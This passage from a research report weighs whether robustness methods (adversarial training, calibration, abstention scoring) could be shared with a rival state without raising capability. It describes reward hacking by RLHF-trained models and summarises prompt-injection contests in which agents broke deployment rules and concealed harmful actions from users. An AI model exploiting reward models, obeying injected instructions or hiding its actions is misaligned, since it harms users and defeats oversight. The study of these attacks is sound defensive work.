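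Two later studies point to CLIP's training data as the source of its robustness. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), models trained on ImageNet photographs with their captions followed roughly the same line as ordinary classifiers trained on the same photographs, so learning from language did not by itself make them more robust. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) attributes CLIP's robustness mainly to the diversity of the pretraining data, not its size.

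CLIP saw sketches and sculptures in its web training data, which helps explain its advantage on tests that contain them and perhaps makes that advantage less impressive. According to *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), the advantage disappears when researchers measure ordinary accuracy on a large set of web photographs instead of ImageNet. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP generally did no better than standard models on changes other than natural shifts.

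### Reversals hidden in an average

A strong overall correlation can hide a large group of images on which better models do worse. Suppose classifier B is more accurate than classifier A on summer photographs. On 100 winter photographs, B gets 77 right and A gets 70. But on the 75 that show vehicles in woodland, B gets 57 right and A gets 60. B is more accurate overall only because it gets 20 of the 25 photographs of open fields right, while A gets 10.

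In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked in standard tests for groups of shifted images on which models with higher ordinary accuracy tended to do worse. They trained up to 4,200 models for each data set, recorded which shifted images each model got right, and used an algorithm to search for the subset with the most negative correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was +0.86 over all 71,433 images and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. For wildlife cameras in a new place, it was +0.89 over all the images and −0.77 on about a sixth of them.

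An algorithm that searches for a negative correlation may find one by chance. Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by testing the result on models not used in the search, and the negative correlation on X-rays held even when those models had entirely different designs. Randomly chosen subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation. In a data set of sketches, the algorithm found a negative correlation in only a small subset, about 6 per cent of the images. The reversals in the other data sets are therefore real, but finding them required the correct labels for the shifted images, which someone deploying a model would not have in advance.

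The choice of tests may also exaggerate how general the line is. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ordinary training with methods designed for unfamiliar conditions on seven data sets and found that ordinary training, done carefully, worked as well as any of them. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, reply that most such tests never change the misleading cue. If cows stand on grass in the test as well, it can't reveal the benefit of teaching a model to ignore grass. They argue that a test able to reveal reliance on misleading cues shouldn't show a strong positive line.

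### Vision-language models

Models that combine images with language, such as CLIP and its successors, show a different relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under changed conditions than ordinary classifiers do. *LCA-on-the-Line* (Shi, Gare and colleagues, 2024) compared 36 classifiers trained on ImageNet labels with 39 vision-language models. Within each family, ImageNet accuracy predicted accuracy on most of the shifted sets well. Across both families together, R² was still 0.962 for ImageNet-V2, but it was 0.273 for ObjectNet and below 0.1 for three harder sets. One of those three was ImageNet-A, where accuracy tracked capability almost perfectly in Ren and colleagues' study. A standard ResNet-50 classifier scored 73.3 per cent on ImageNet and 31.6 on ObjectNet, while a CLIP model built on the same design scored 57.9 and 39.8. A government estimating the robustness of a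 rival's model from its ordinary accuracy would need to know which family the model belonged to.

The reversals that Salaudeen and colleagues found did not appear in vision-language models, whose ordinary and shifted accuracies correlated at 0.62 or more on the same difficult subsets. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness. The models were not specifically trained on either set of images, so both sets may have been unfamiliar, or both may have been in the web data the models learned from. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) raise the second problem for web-trained models in general, since a test of unfamiliar styles is weak evidence of robustness if the training data already included those styles.

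More capable models still lose accuracy on unfamiliar images. In *OODBench* (2026), GPT-4o scored 86.7 per cent on ordinary images and 74.9 and 58.9 per cent on two sets of shifted ones. Gemini, when prompted to reason first, fell from 92.7 per cent to about 69 per cent on both shifted sets. Two models are too few to show whether accuracy on shifted images has a linear relationship with accuracy on ordinary ones, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Evidence on satellite images is especially scarce. *RemoteShield* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely tested how vision-language models for Earth observation perform when images and instructions are both imperfect.

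Architecture may matter as well as data. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests classifiers on images with gradually stronger changes, such as snow. Larger classifiers were more robust, partly because they were more accurate to begin with, but the VMamba architecture did better than others with comparable ImageNet accuracy.

### What a helper would pass on

Where accuracy under changed conditions rises linearly with accuracy on the original test, classifiers become more robust by becoming more accurate overall, so teaching someone to make a classifier more robust also teaches them to make it more accurate. For example, if a government wanted a rival's satellite classifier to make fewer mistakes in later years, the most dependable help would be a better model or better training, and either would also improve the classifier on the images it already handles.

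The methods that lift models above the line are not obviously safer to share, because one of them, varied pretraining data, is also a main contributor to capability. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) describes a way of fine-tuning CLIP models that improved their robustness on satellite images from new countries and later years, but the method was also designed to raise ordinary accuracy.

Shi and colleagues came closer to a method that leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged. They retrained the last layer of several classifiers so that a near miss, such as calling an ostrich a crane, counted as a smaller error than calling it a lion. They then averaged the new layer with an ordinary one. For one ResNet-50, ImageNet accuracy hardly moved, from 79.5 to 79.8 per cent, while accuracy on artistic renditions rose from 36.5 to 42.5 per cent. The method is almost capability-neutral if capability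 is measured by ordinary accuracy. But an army whose classifier improved that much in snow would have a more useful weapon in winter, because the classifier would be better at identifying tanks to attack as well as ambulances to spare. Taori and colleagues list autonomous weapons among the harmful uses that more reliable machine learning could make possible.

Sharing tests with a rival gives away less than sharing training methods. A government could warn a rival that classifiers with 95 per cent accuracy may do no better than chance when the sensor changes, or explain how to search for groups of images on which models that are better overall do worse. The warning alone wouldn't improve any classifier, and it might persuade commanders not to rely on one they haven't tested in the new conditions. The rival could still benefit by testing its existing classifiers with the new sensor and choosing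 the one that kept working.

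## Training experiments and public contests on resistance to attack

An attacker looks for the inputs that a model handles worst, so resistance to attack need not rise with accuracy the way resistance to changed weather often does. Training experiments show that models can be made more resistant with little or sometimes no loss of ordinary accuracy, and that larger models without such training are not reliably harder to attack. In public contests, capability explained little of the difference in resistance between developers' models.

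### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training reduces a model's average error on its training examples. Adversarial training reduces the error on the worst version of each example that an attacker could produce:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, f is the classifier and θ is its weights. The attacker adds a change δ from a set S of allowed changes, and the loss L grows as the classifier's answer gets further from the correct label. In the inner maximum, the attacker picks the change that raises the loss most, and in the outer minimum, the developer picks the weights that keep that loss as low as possible. In practice, an algorithm alternates between searching for a damaging change to each image and adjusting the weights to reduce the loss that change causes.

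With the usual ten search steps per image, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary round, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The training prepares a classifier only for the changes in S. In the standard test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range, which is hard to see. An army that trained its vehicle classifier this way would have little assurance that the classifier could recognize a tank with patterns painted on it, because the paint changes some pixels by far more.

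### The case for a trade-off

Adversarial training can raise or lower ordinary accuracy, depending on the amount of training data. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that it raised accuracy when they had few training images, especially of handwritten digits. The benefit shrank with more images, and on the full data sets adversarial training lowered accuracy. They also proved that the loss is unavoidable for some kinds of data.

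Their proof also applies to the vehicle classifier. Suppose photographs of tanks and buses contain one strong cue, the vehicle's outline, which indicates the right label 95 per cent of the time. They also contain thousands of faint cues, such as slight differences in texture, each barely better than a guess. Together, the faint cues give the right label more than 99 per cent of the time. The attacker's changes are too small to alter the outline but large enough to give every faint cue the value it would have in the other class.

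Now compare an untouched tank whose outline happens to look like a bus with an attacked bus whose outline is normal. In both photographs the outline points to "bus" and the faint cues point to "tank", so the classifier has to treat them alike. Conflicts of this kind make up 5 per cent of untouched photographs. A classifier that is right on 99 per cent of untouched photographs can get at most a fifth of the conflicts wrong, so it must usually side with the faint cues. Under attack, however, 95 per cent of photographs contain the conflict and the outline is right in all of them. The classifier now gets at most a fifth of these right, or 19 per cent of all photographs. In general, if the strong cue is right with probability p and the ordinary error rate is e,

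accuracy under attack ≤ e · p / (1 − p)

When p is 0.95, a classifier with 99 per cent ordinary accuracy can reach at most 19 per cent accuracy under attack, and one with 96 per cent ordinary accuracy can reach at most 76 per cent. A classifier that uses only the outline scores 95 per cent with or without an attack.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts:

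error under attack = ordinary error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly but that an allowed change could push across a dividing line between classes. For example, suppose a line is cut into strips that alternate between two classes, each as wide as the largest allowed change. A classifier that labels every strip correctly makes no ordinary errors, but an attack can succeed at every point because a border is always within reach. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere is wrong half the time, but no attack can increase its error. The TRADES training method weights the ordinary error and the boundary error, so a developer can choose how much accuracy to give up for resistance to attack.

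Real photographs may not resemble either example. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart the classes are in four image collections. In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attacker can change each value by at most 0.031. If images from different classes are always at least 2r apart, there is a classifier that is accurate and robust to changes of up to r. It picks the class that contains the closest possible image, and an image changed by at most r is still within r of its own class and at least r from every other. Yang and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods, not the data. In support, they added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, to two adversarial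 training methods, and both ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack improved.

The argument shows that such a classifier exists, but not how to train it. Building the one in the proof requires every image that could belong to each class, and a developer has only a sample. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) also argues that the attacker in Tsipras and colleagues' example does not produce proper adversarial examples. In the vehicle version, an attack that gives a bus all the faint cues of a tank has arguably changed what the photograph shows, so it is unfair to count the classifier's answer as a mistake. This problem did occur in the standard test.

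### The accuracy cost in practice

RobustBench is a public leaderboard for adversarially trained image classifiers. It runs the same group of attacks on every entry and, according to the paper *RobustBench*, also accepts results from attacks that outsiders design against a particular defence. The table shows some of its CIFAR-10 results, in per cent. The synthetic images come from image-generating models.

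| Training | Year | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 94.78 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial, early version | 2018 | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| TRADES | 2019 | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| Adversarial, 50 million synthetic images | 2023 | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 300 million synthetic images | 2024 | 93.68 | 73.71 |

The last entry was still at the top in April 2026. Among adversarially trained classifiers, accuracy has risen since 2019 both on ordinary images and under attack, and the gap to the ordinary classifier on ordinary images has shrunk from about ten points to one. That gap understates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the ordinary classifier is a smaller network trained without synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues put the best ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100 per cent, which makes the alignment tax closer to six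 points. Another entry reduces the tax by combining an accurate network with a robust one, and scores 95.19 per cent on ordinary images and 69.71 per cent under attack. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the RobustBench leader scores only 75.22 per cent on ordinary images and 42.66 per cent under attack.

Accuracy measured under attack is an upper limit on a model's robustness, because someone may find a better attack. One defence on the CIFAR-10 list kept 18.50 per cent accuracy against the standard attacks but 7.40 per cent against attacks chosen for it.

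### How far scale goes in vision

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more compute would solve the problem. They trained classifiers with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, then fitted a formula to the results. For synthetic images of perfect quality it is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is the loss, which here combines performance on ordinary and attacked images. N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second, but neither reduces E. The fitted E corresponds to about 90 per cent accuracy under attack.

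Even that limit is out of practical reach. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that training a classifier to reach it, on the task of sorting tiny pictures into ten classes, would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 modern AI chips. This is roughly eight million times the compute needed to train a language model with 10 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens. But with a better balance between network size and data, a network less than a third the size of the previous record holder beat it by about one point at the same compute budget.

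To find out why the limit is not 100 per cent, three of the researchers tried to label the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best classifier. Assuming people would label all the other images correctly, average human accuracy on the whole attacked set would be 90.46 per cent, close to the limit from the formula. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had removed any clear sign of the original object or produced a convincing picture of something else. Excluding those images raises the classifier's accuracy under attack from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent and the human estimate to 96.46 per cent. Invalid test images therefore explain part of the remaining gap, but most of the classifier's failures are on images that people can still recognise. The human estimate is based on a small sample of three researchers, and the attacks were designed to fool the classifier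 rather than people.

*The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* also finds that scale helps but is not the only factor. On average, a tenfold increase in model size reduced the success of attacks on vision models by about 13.4 per cent, and a tenfold increase in data reduced it by about 3.2 per cent. But some models trained on small, carefully chosen collections resisted attacks better than others trained on far more images.

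### Language models with and without adversarial training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of whether larger language models are harder to attack in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They trained Pythia models in ten sizes, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights, and Qwen2.5 models of up to 14 billion weights on simple classification tasks, such as recognising spam or telling whether a film review is positive. They then attacked the models by adding text that an algorithm had chosen to change the model's answer. They counted an attack as successful only if the model had been right beforehand, so a weak model's ordinary mistakes did not make it look easier to attack.

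Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 per cent of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On a task of identifying the longer of two words, size made no difference. The results for Qwen2.5 were just as mixed.

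Accuracy also does not reliably predict resistance to attack, even when the attack is only a wrong suggestion. In *Wavering Oracles* (2026), SmolLM3-3B answered 68.5 per cent of questions correctly and Llama 4 Maverick answered 67.7 per cent. But SmolLM3-3B gave up every correct answer when someone suggested a wrong one, so it scored zero on a measure of staying right under pressure. Llama 4 Maverick scored 58.1 per cent on the same measure.

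Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers in rounds. In each round they attacked the current model, added the new attacks to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks the attacks' success rate fell from over 90 per cent to under 20 per cent in five rounds, and with more rounds it fell below 5 per cent for models of every size.

Larger models learned more from each example but needed more compute to reach the same resistance. For example, if a small model needs 20 rounds at 1 unit of compute each, and a model ten times its size needs 6 rounds at 10 units each, the large model needs less than a third of the examples but uses 60 units of compute instead of 20. Large models that started out harder to attack stayed harder to attack during training, but the gap did not grow. They adapted better to an attack slightly different from the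 one used in training. No model of any size reliably resisted an attack that differed more.

These experiments also provide limited evidence on capability-neutrality. Accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or improved during adversarial training, with no sign of the loss of accuracy seen in image classifiers. But Howe and colleagues measured accuracy only on the task itself, where most models were already close to their best, not general capability. Every round also included ordinary examples, so some of the improvement may come from extra training on the task.

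More compute helps the attacker as well. The odds of a successful attack, which are the success rate ρ divided by the failure rate, grew roughly as a power of the attacker's compute κ:

ρ / (1 − ρ) = c · κ^a

If a were 0.5, a hundred times as much compute would multiply the odds by ten and raise a 1 per cent success rate to about 9 per cent. Howe and colleagues also calculated how much compute an attacker needs to maintain a 2 per cent success rate as the defender trains for longer. At every model size tested, the attacker could keep up with a doubling of the defender's compute by less than doubling its own. This advantage shrank as models grew. If that trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more compute than defending it, but Howe and colleagues have not tested models anywhere near that size.

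### Reward models

Adversarial training can also protect one model from another. In RLHF, a reward model scores the answers of the model being trained, and training pushes that model towards high-scoring answers. If the reward model has weaknesses, the trained model can learn to exploit them and get high scores for poor answers, which researchers call reward hacking.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained reward models and two kinds of search model, retrievers and rerankers, to resist text that gets a higher score than it should. Retrievers find passages that may answer a query, and rerankers put those passages in order. The training penalised a model whenever an altered text outscored the original. The table compares models before and after training with a combination of such methods. "Edits needed" is the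 average number of small text errors an attacker had to introduce to succeed, with a maximum of 512.

| Model | Ordinary performance | Edits needed | Irrelevant sentence raises the score, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 57.0 → 57.7 | 63 → 163 | 31.2 → 10.4 |
| Reranker | 61.5 → 62.4 | 122 → 273 | 21.1 → 0.3 |
| Reward model | 63.3 → 62.9 | 98 → 276 | 2.3 → 0.03 |

The training raised resistance considerably and barely changed ordinary performance, so by this measure it was close to capability-neutral. Attackers with enough attempts still succeeded in most cases, so the models were not safe. Defences also transferred poorly between types of attack. For example, training against edited words gave little reliable protection against inserted sentences and sometimes made models more vulnerable to them.

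Tamber and colleagues also used each version of a larger reward model to train an 8-billion-weight chat model, and an AI judge compared the results. The judge preferred the answers of the chat model trained with the robust version in 46 per cent of comparisons and those of the other chat model in 40 to 43 per cent, depending on the settings. The judge's preferences do not measure general capability. Still, a method that leaves the reward model about as accurate as before can improve the system trained with it, and a state that shared the method would also share that improvement.

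### Two public contests

Training experiments use attacks chosen in advance, mostly on small models, while contests expose commercial systems to people who change their methods when one fails. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran two large contests with government institutes and AI developers. Both concerned tool-using agents, such as shopping assistants or programs that edit code.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the earlier contest, held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break the rules of their deployment, for example by revealing a patient's records. They succeeded more than 60,000 times, and repeatedly with every model. Attacks hidden in material that the model read succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions, compared with 5.7 per cent for attacks that the user typed. When the organisers later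 replayed a selection of successful attacks, most models broke the rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts.

The study reports "minimal to no consistent correlation" between capability and robustness. According to the study, o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed substantially in resistance to attack, and GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o but not proportionally more resistant. Models that spent more time reasoning before they answered were not reliably safer.

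The conclusion is a little stronger than the evidence supports. The study also reports a "non-negligible" tendency for more capable models to be less vulnerable, and a few pairs in which the more capable model is the more vulnerable one do not refute it. If two scores follow a bell curve and correlate at r, the chance that a random pair of models comes in the same order on both is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. Even with a correlation of 0.5, a third of pairs would be in opposite orders. The contest does rule out a relationship as close as the one between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on new photographs.

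*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the later contest, which covered only prompt injection. An attack generally counted as a success only if the agent carried out a harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final message to the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

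Across 13 models, the correlation between a model's score on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, and the success rate of attacks on it was −0.31. More capable models were slightly harder to attack, whereas the jailbreak correlations from 2024 were weak and in the opposite direction. But the p-value was 0.3, so unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least this strong about three times in ten. The 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.74 to +0.29, so the data are compatible with a fairly strong relationship or with none.

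Uneven effort may also have affected the results, because participants chose which models to attack and a few skilled people found a large share of the successful attacks. The organisers hid the models' names, and most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers. The organisers also replayed 2,679 successful attacks on every model, leaving some out for models that cannot read images. The replayed attacks succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 45 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53 per cent against Qwen3 VL. Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer the weakest model, but the developers ranked in broadly the same order as before.

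### Why capability matters within a family but not across the field

Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the developer and its training recipe affect resistance to attack more than capability does, as other researchers have found for other safety scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85 per cent on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time against Gemini and 4.8 per cent against Kimi. Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, however, resistance rose with capability. Attacks succeeded 1.3 per cent of the time against Haiku, the least capable model, 1.0 per cent against Sonnet and 0.5 per cent against Opus, the most capable. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was also more capable and more resistant than Nova 1 Premier.

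The two findings are compatible because attack success rates differ much more between developers than within a model family. Attacks succeeded 2.6 times as often against Haiku as against Opus. If Google released a more capable model that improved on Gemini 2.5 Pro by the same factor, attacks would still succeed against it about 3.3 per cent of the time, two and a half times as often as against Haiku, the weakest Claude model. With gaps that large between developers, a modest effect of capability is easy to miss among 13 models.

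Howe and colleagues' experiments suggest why capability might help more within a model family than across developers. Size alone did little for classifiers without adversarial training, but larger models learned more from each adversarial example. If a developer gives all its models similar safety training, the larger ones should therefore benefit more. The chat versions of Qwen2.5, the only models in the study that had already been through safety training, fit this account, as the larger ones better resisted attacks meant to draw out harmful answers. Safety training differs across developers, so a large model with little of it can be easier to attack than a small model with a lot.

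The contest results are not enough to confirm this. Three models fall into any given order by chance one time in six, and Anthropic may simply have put more safety work into its most capable model. The models also ran under different settings, since Haiku could reason before answering while Opus and Sonnet could not. Reasoning seemed to help Kimi K2 in the replayed attacks, where 30 per cent of attacks succeeded with it and 35 per cent without. If it helped Haiku too, the true gap between Haiku and Opus is wider than the one measured in the contest. A proper test would train models of several sizes from one family on the same safety data and then let people attack them, which would combine the control of the training experiments with the contests' adaptable attackers.

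### Passing on attacks and defences

A state that wanted to help a rival resist attack would have little to reveal about the basic method, adversarial training, because researchers published it years ago. The compute and the collection of attacks to train on are harder to get. Sharing the attacks is risky because they often work on many models. In the 2026 contest, attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, while none of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. The organisers gave each developer the attacks on its own models and on open ones, and gave the full set only to British and American government institutes. They published only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen and on no closed model. A government could likewise share only attacks that fail against its own systems, but the rival's developers would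 learn least about the strongest attackers from those.

Resistance to attack also has military value that accuracy scores do not measure. An army that taught a rival to harden its vehicle classifier could no longer fool that classifier in a war, even if the classifier became no better at labelling ordinary photographs. The case for helping a rival is stronger where both sides fear a third party. For instance, neither government would want someone else to plant false instructions in the material an AI agent reads when summarising warnings of a missile attack.

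## Measurements of confidence and abstention

More accurate models are not always better calibrated, and the relationship between accuracy and calibration has changed with new model designs. Developers can correct much of a model's overconfidence without changing any of its answers. Getting a model to decline the right questions is harder, and the models that answer the most questions correctly are often not the best at it.

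### Why accurate networks became overconfident

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues compared old and new image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, had a calibration error of 4.85 per cent. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was far too high and its calibration error was 16.53 per cent. Calibration error also grew when they made a ResNet deeper or wider.

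Their explanation starts with the loss that training reduces, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Once a large network labels nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce this loss further only by becoming more confident. Going from 90 to 99 per cent confidence in a correct label cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010. The network is right less often on new images, so the extra confidence is unjustified there. In one training run, the network's error rate on new images fell from 29 to 27 per cent while its probabilities for those images got worse.

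### Temperature scaling step by step

Guo and colleagues also found that temperature scaling, the adjustment behind the tuned scores in Ren and colleagues' comparison, removed most of the error. If z is a label's raw score and T is the positive number that divides every score, the new probability is

p(label k) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

The sum runs over all the labels. Suppose the army's vehicle classifier gives one photograph the raw scores below, and its engineer sets T to 2.

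| Label | Raw score | Probability before, % | Score divided by 2 | Probability after, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 4 | 83.1 | 2 | 57.9 |
| Truck | 2 | 11.2 | 1 | 21.3 |
| Bus | 1 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 12.9 |
| Ambulance | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 7.8 |

The classifier is now much less confident, but its answer is still "tank". Dividing every label's score by the same positive number keeps the scores in the same order, as does converting them to probabilities, so the answer stays the same for every photograph and accuracy does not change. The claim that this method is capability-neutral therefore follows from arithmetic, while most such claims depend on experiments, which might come out differently on another model or test.

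To choose T, the engineer needs labelled photographs that the classifier did not train on. Suppose a simpler classifier only distinguishes tanks from buses, and its winning score is always 3 higher than the other, which gives 95 per cent confidence every time. If it is right on 80 per cent of the labelled photographs, its confidence should be 80 per cent. That corresponds to a gap of 1.39 between the scores, so T is 3/1.39, or about 2.2. In real classifiers the gap varies between photographs, so an algorithm finds the T that makes the correct labels most probable overall, which takes a fraction of a second.

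In Guo and colleagues' tests, temperature scaling reduced the ResNet's calibration error from 16.53 to 1.26 per cent and LeNet's from 4.85 to 2.02 per cent. The ResNet, the more accurate network, was worse calibrated than LeNet before the correction and better calibrated after it. A comparison across models can therefore depend on whether developers have applied this correction, which takes little compute. It didn't help on a set of news articles where the error was already below 1 per cent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still calls temperature scaling the simplest and most effective way to recalibrate a trained model.

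Some of the alternatives to temperature scaling that Guo and colleagues tested can change the label a model chooses, because they sort predictions into groups and give each group a new confidence. These methods tended to lower accuracy. Temperature scaling leaves a system's answers unchanged only if the system always gives its top-ranked answer. A chatbot that picks words at random according to their probabilities would write differently at another temperature, so its developer would have to rescale the reported confidence without changing the probabilities used to choose words.

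### What rescaling cannot fix

Temperature scaling relies on the labelled photographs resembling the ones the classifier will be used on. If the tank-and-bus classifier is right on 80 per cent of summer photographs and 60 per cent of winter ones, a temperature chosen on the summer photographs still gives 80 per cent confidence on the winter ones. The calibration error is 20 points, and the engineer can't correct it without labelled winter photographs.

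Temperature scaling also does little for discrimination. With two labels, it never changes the ranking of photographs by confidence. With more labels, it can change the ranking, but it is not designed to move wrong answers to the bottom.

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested on a large scale how distribution shift affects calibration. They fitted the temperature for temperature scaling on ordinary ImageNet photographs, then tested the models on images that were blurred, pixelated or otherwise degraded. Calibration error generally rose with the severity of the degradation, with or without temperature scaling.

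### Later image classifiers

Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image models and found that some of the most accurate were also among the best calibrated, which contradicts the idea that accurate networks are generally overconfident. These models included vision transformers, which use a design first developed for language. Their advantage in calibration remained after temperature scaling, so it wasn't only a matter of average confidence.

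Model size had a small effect on calibration. Within most model families, larger models had slightly higher calibration error on ordinary images and lower calibration error on badly degraded ones. More training data made models more accurate but had no consistent effect on calibration. One architecture had calibration errors of 1.85, 1.82 and 1.85 per cent after pre-training on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. Minderer and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than size or data, although they did not isolate which part of the architecture was responsible.

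They also found that the measure itself can create a correlation with accuracy. Even a perfectly calibrated model shows a gap between confidence and accuracy in each group of predictions, because the accuracy of a small group varies by chance. With 100 images in a group, the average chance gap is about 4 percentage points if the true accuracy is 50 per cent and 1.7 points if it is 95 per cent, so the more accurate of two perfectly calibrated models looks better calibrated. In one set of models, changing the number of groups alone turned a positive relationship between accuracy and calibration into a negative one.

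### Calibration and size in language models

An early study of language models, *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020), found that larger models were usually both more accurate and better calibrated, whereas Guo and colleagues had found that larger image models were worse calibrated. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found the same as the 2020 study for Anthropic models with between 800 million and 52 billion weights, whose calibration on multiple-choice questions with lettered options improved with size in almost all cases.

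The result depended on the format. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", even the largest model chose it too rarely, and both accuracy and calibration got worse. Larger models were more accurate and better calibrated, but a given model was not noticeably better calibrated on the tasks where it was more accurate.

They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. After training on trivia, the largest model had an 86 per cent chance of scoring a question it usually got right above one it usually got wrong, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On a test of completing passages from stories, the figure was 61 per cent, and the model's predictions of success were far too low. Adding story passages and other tasks to the training raised the figure to 85 per cent. Larger models transferred the skill to new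 tasks better than smaller ones, but models still needed training on a kind of question to predict well whether they could answer it.

*LitCab* (2023) found that larger models in a family were better calibrated on short-phrase answers, but not necessarily on longer ones. GPT2-XL was better calibrated than LLaMA-30B, despite being smaller and less accurate. Preference-based fine-tuning can also worsen calibration in models of any size.

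All these models are several generations old. More recent tests of leading models mostly measure whether a model declines to answer when it should, which depends on both how accurate its confidence is and how it uses that confidence.

### Why guessing pays

A well-calibrated model may still guess. Suppose a language model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. Its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but if it names a date, it will almost certainly be wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pre-training produces such errors even if the training text contains no mistakes. For facts that follow no pattern, a calibrated model that has only been pre-trained should have an error rate at least about as high as the fraction of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data.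 If a fifth of birthdays appear once, it should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. To avoid these errors, the model needs to learn not to answer when its probabilities are too low.

Most benchmarks discourage models from learning to say "I don't know" when they are unsure. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit. Developers who use these scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to choose the one that guesses.

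OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article about the same research, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, and declined 1 per cent. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and declined 52 per cent. The older model was slightly more accurate across all the questions, but when the models gave an answer, the newer one was right 46 per cent of the time and the older one 24 per cent.

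Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how much a mistake costs. If it should answer only when its chance of being right is above t, a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then expects to score

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50 per cent, 3 points for 75 per cent and 9 points for 90 per cent.

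*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version of the work, tests how scoring affects the case for a simple safeguard. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice, checks whether the two answers agree, and declines if they don't. The table shows the results, in per cent, when nobody told the model how its answers would be scored. The shares of wrong and declined answers are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a percentage point because of rounding.

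| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Declined, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
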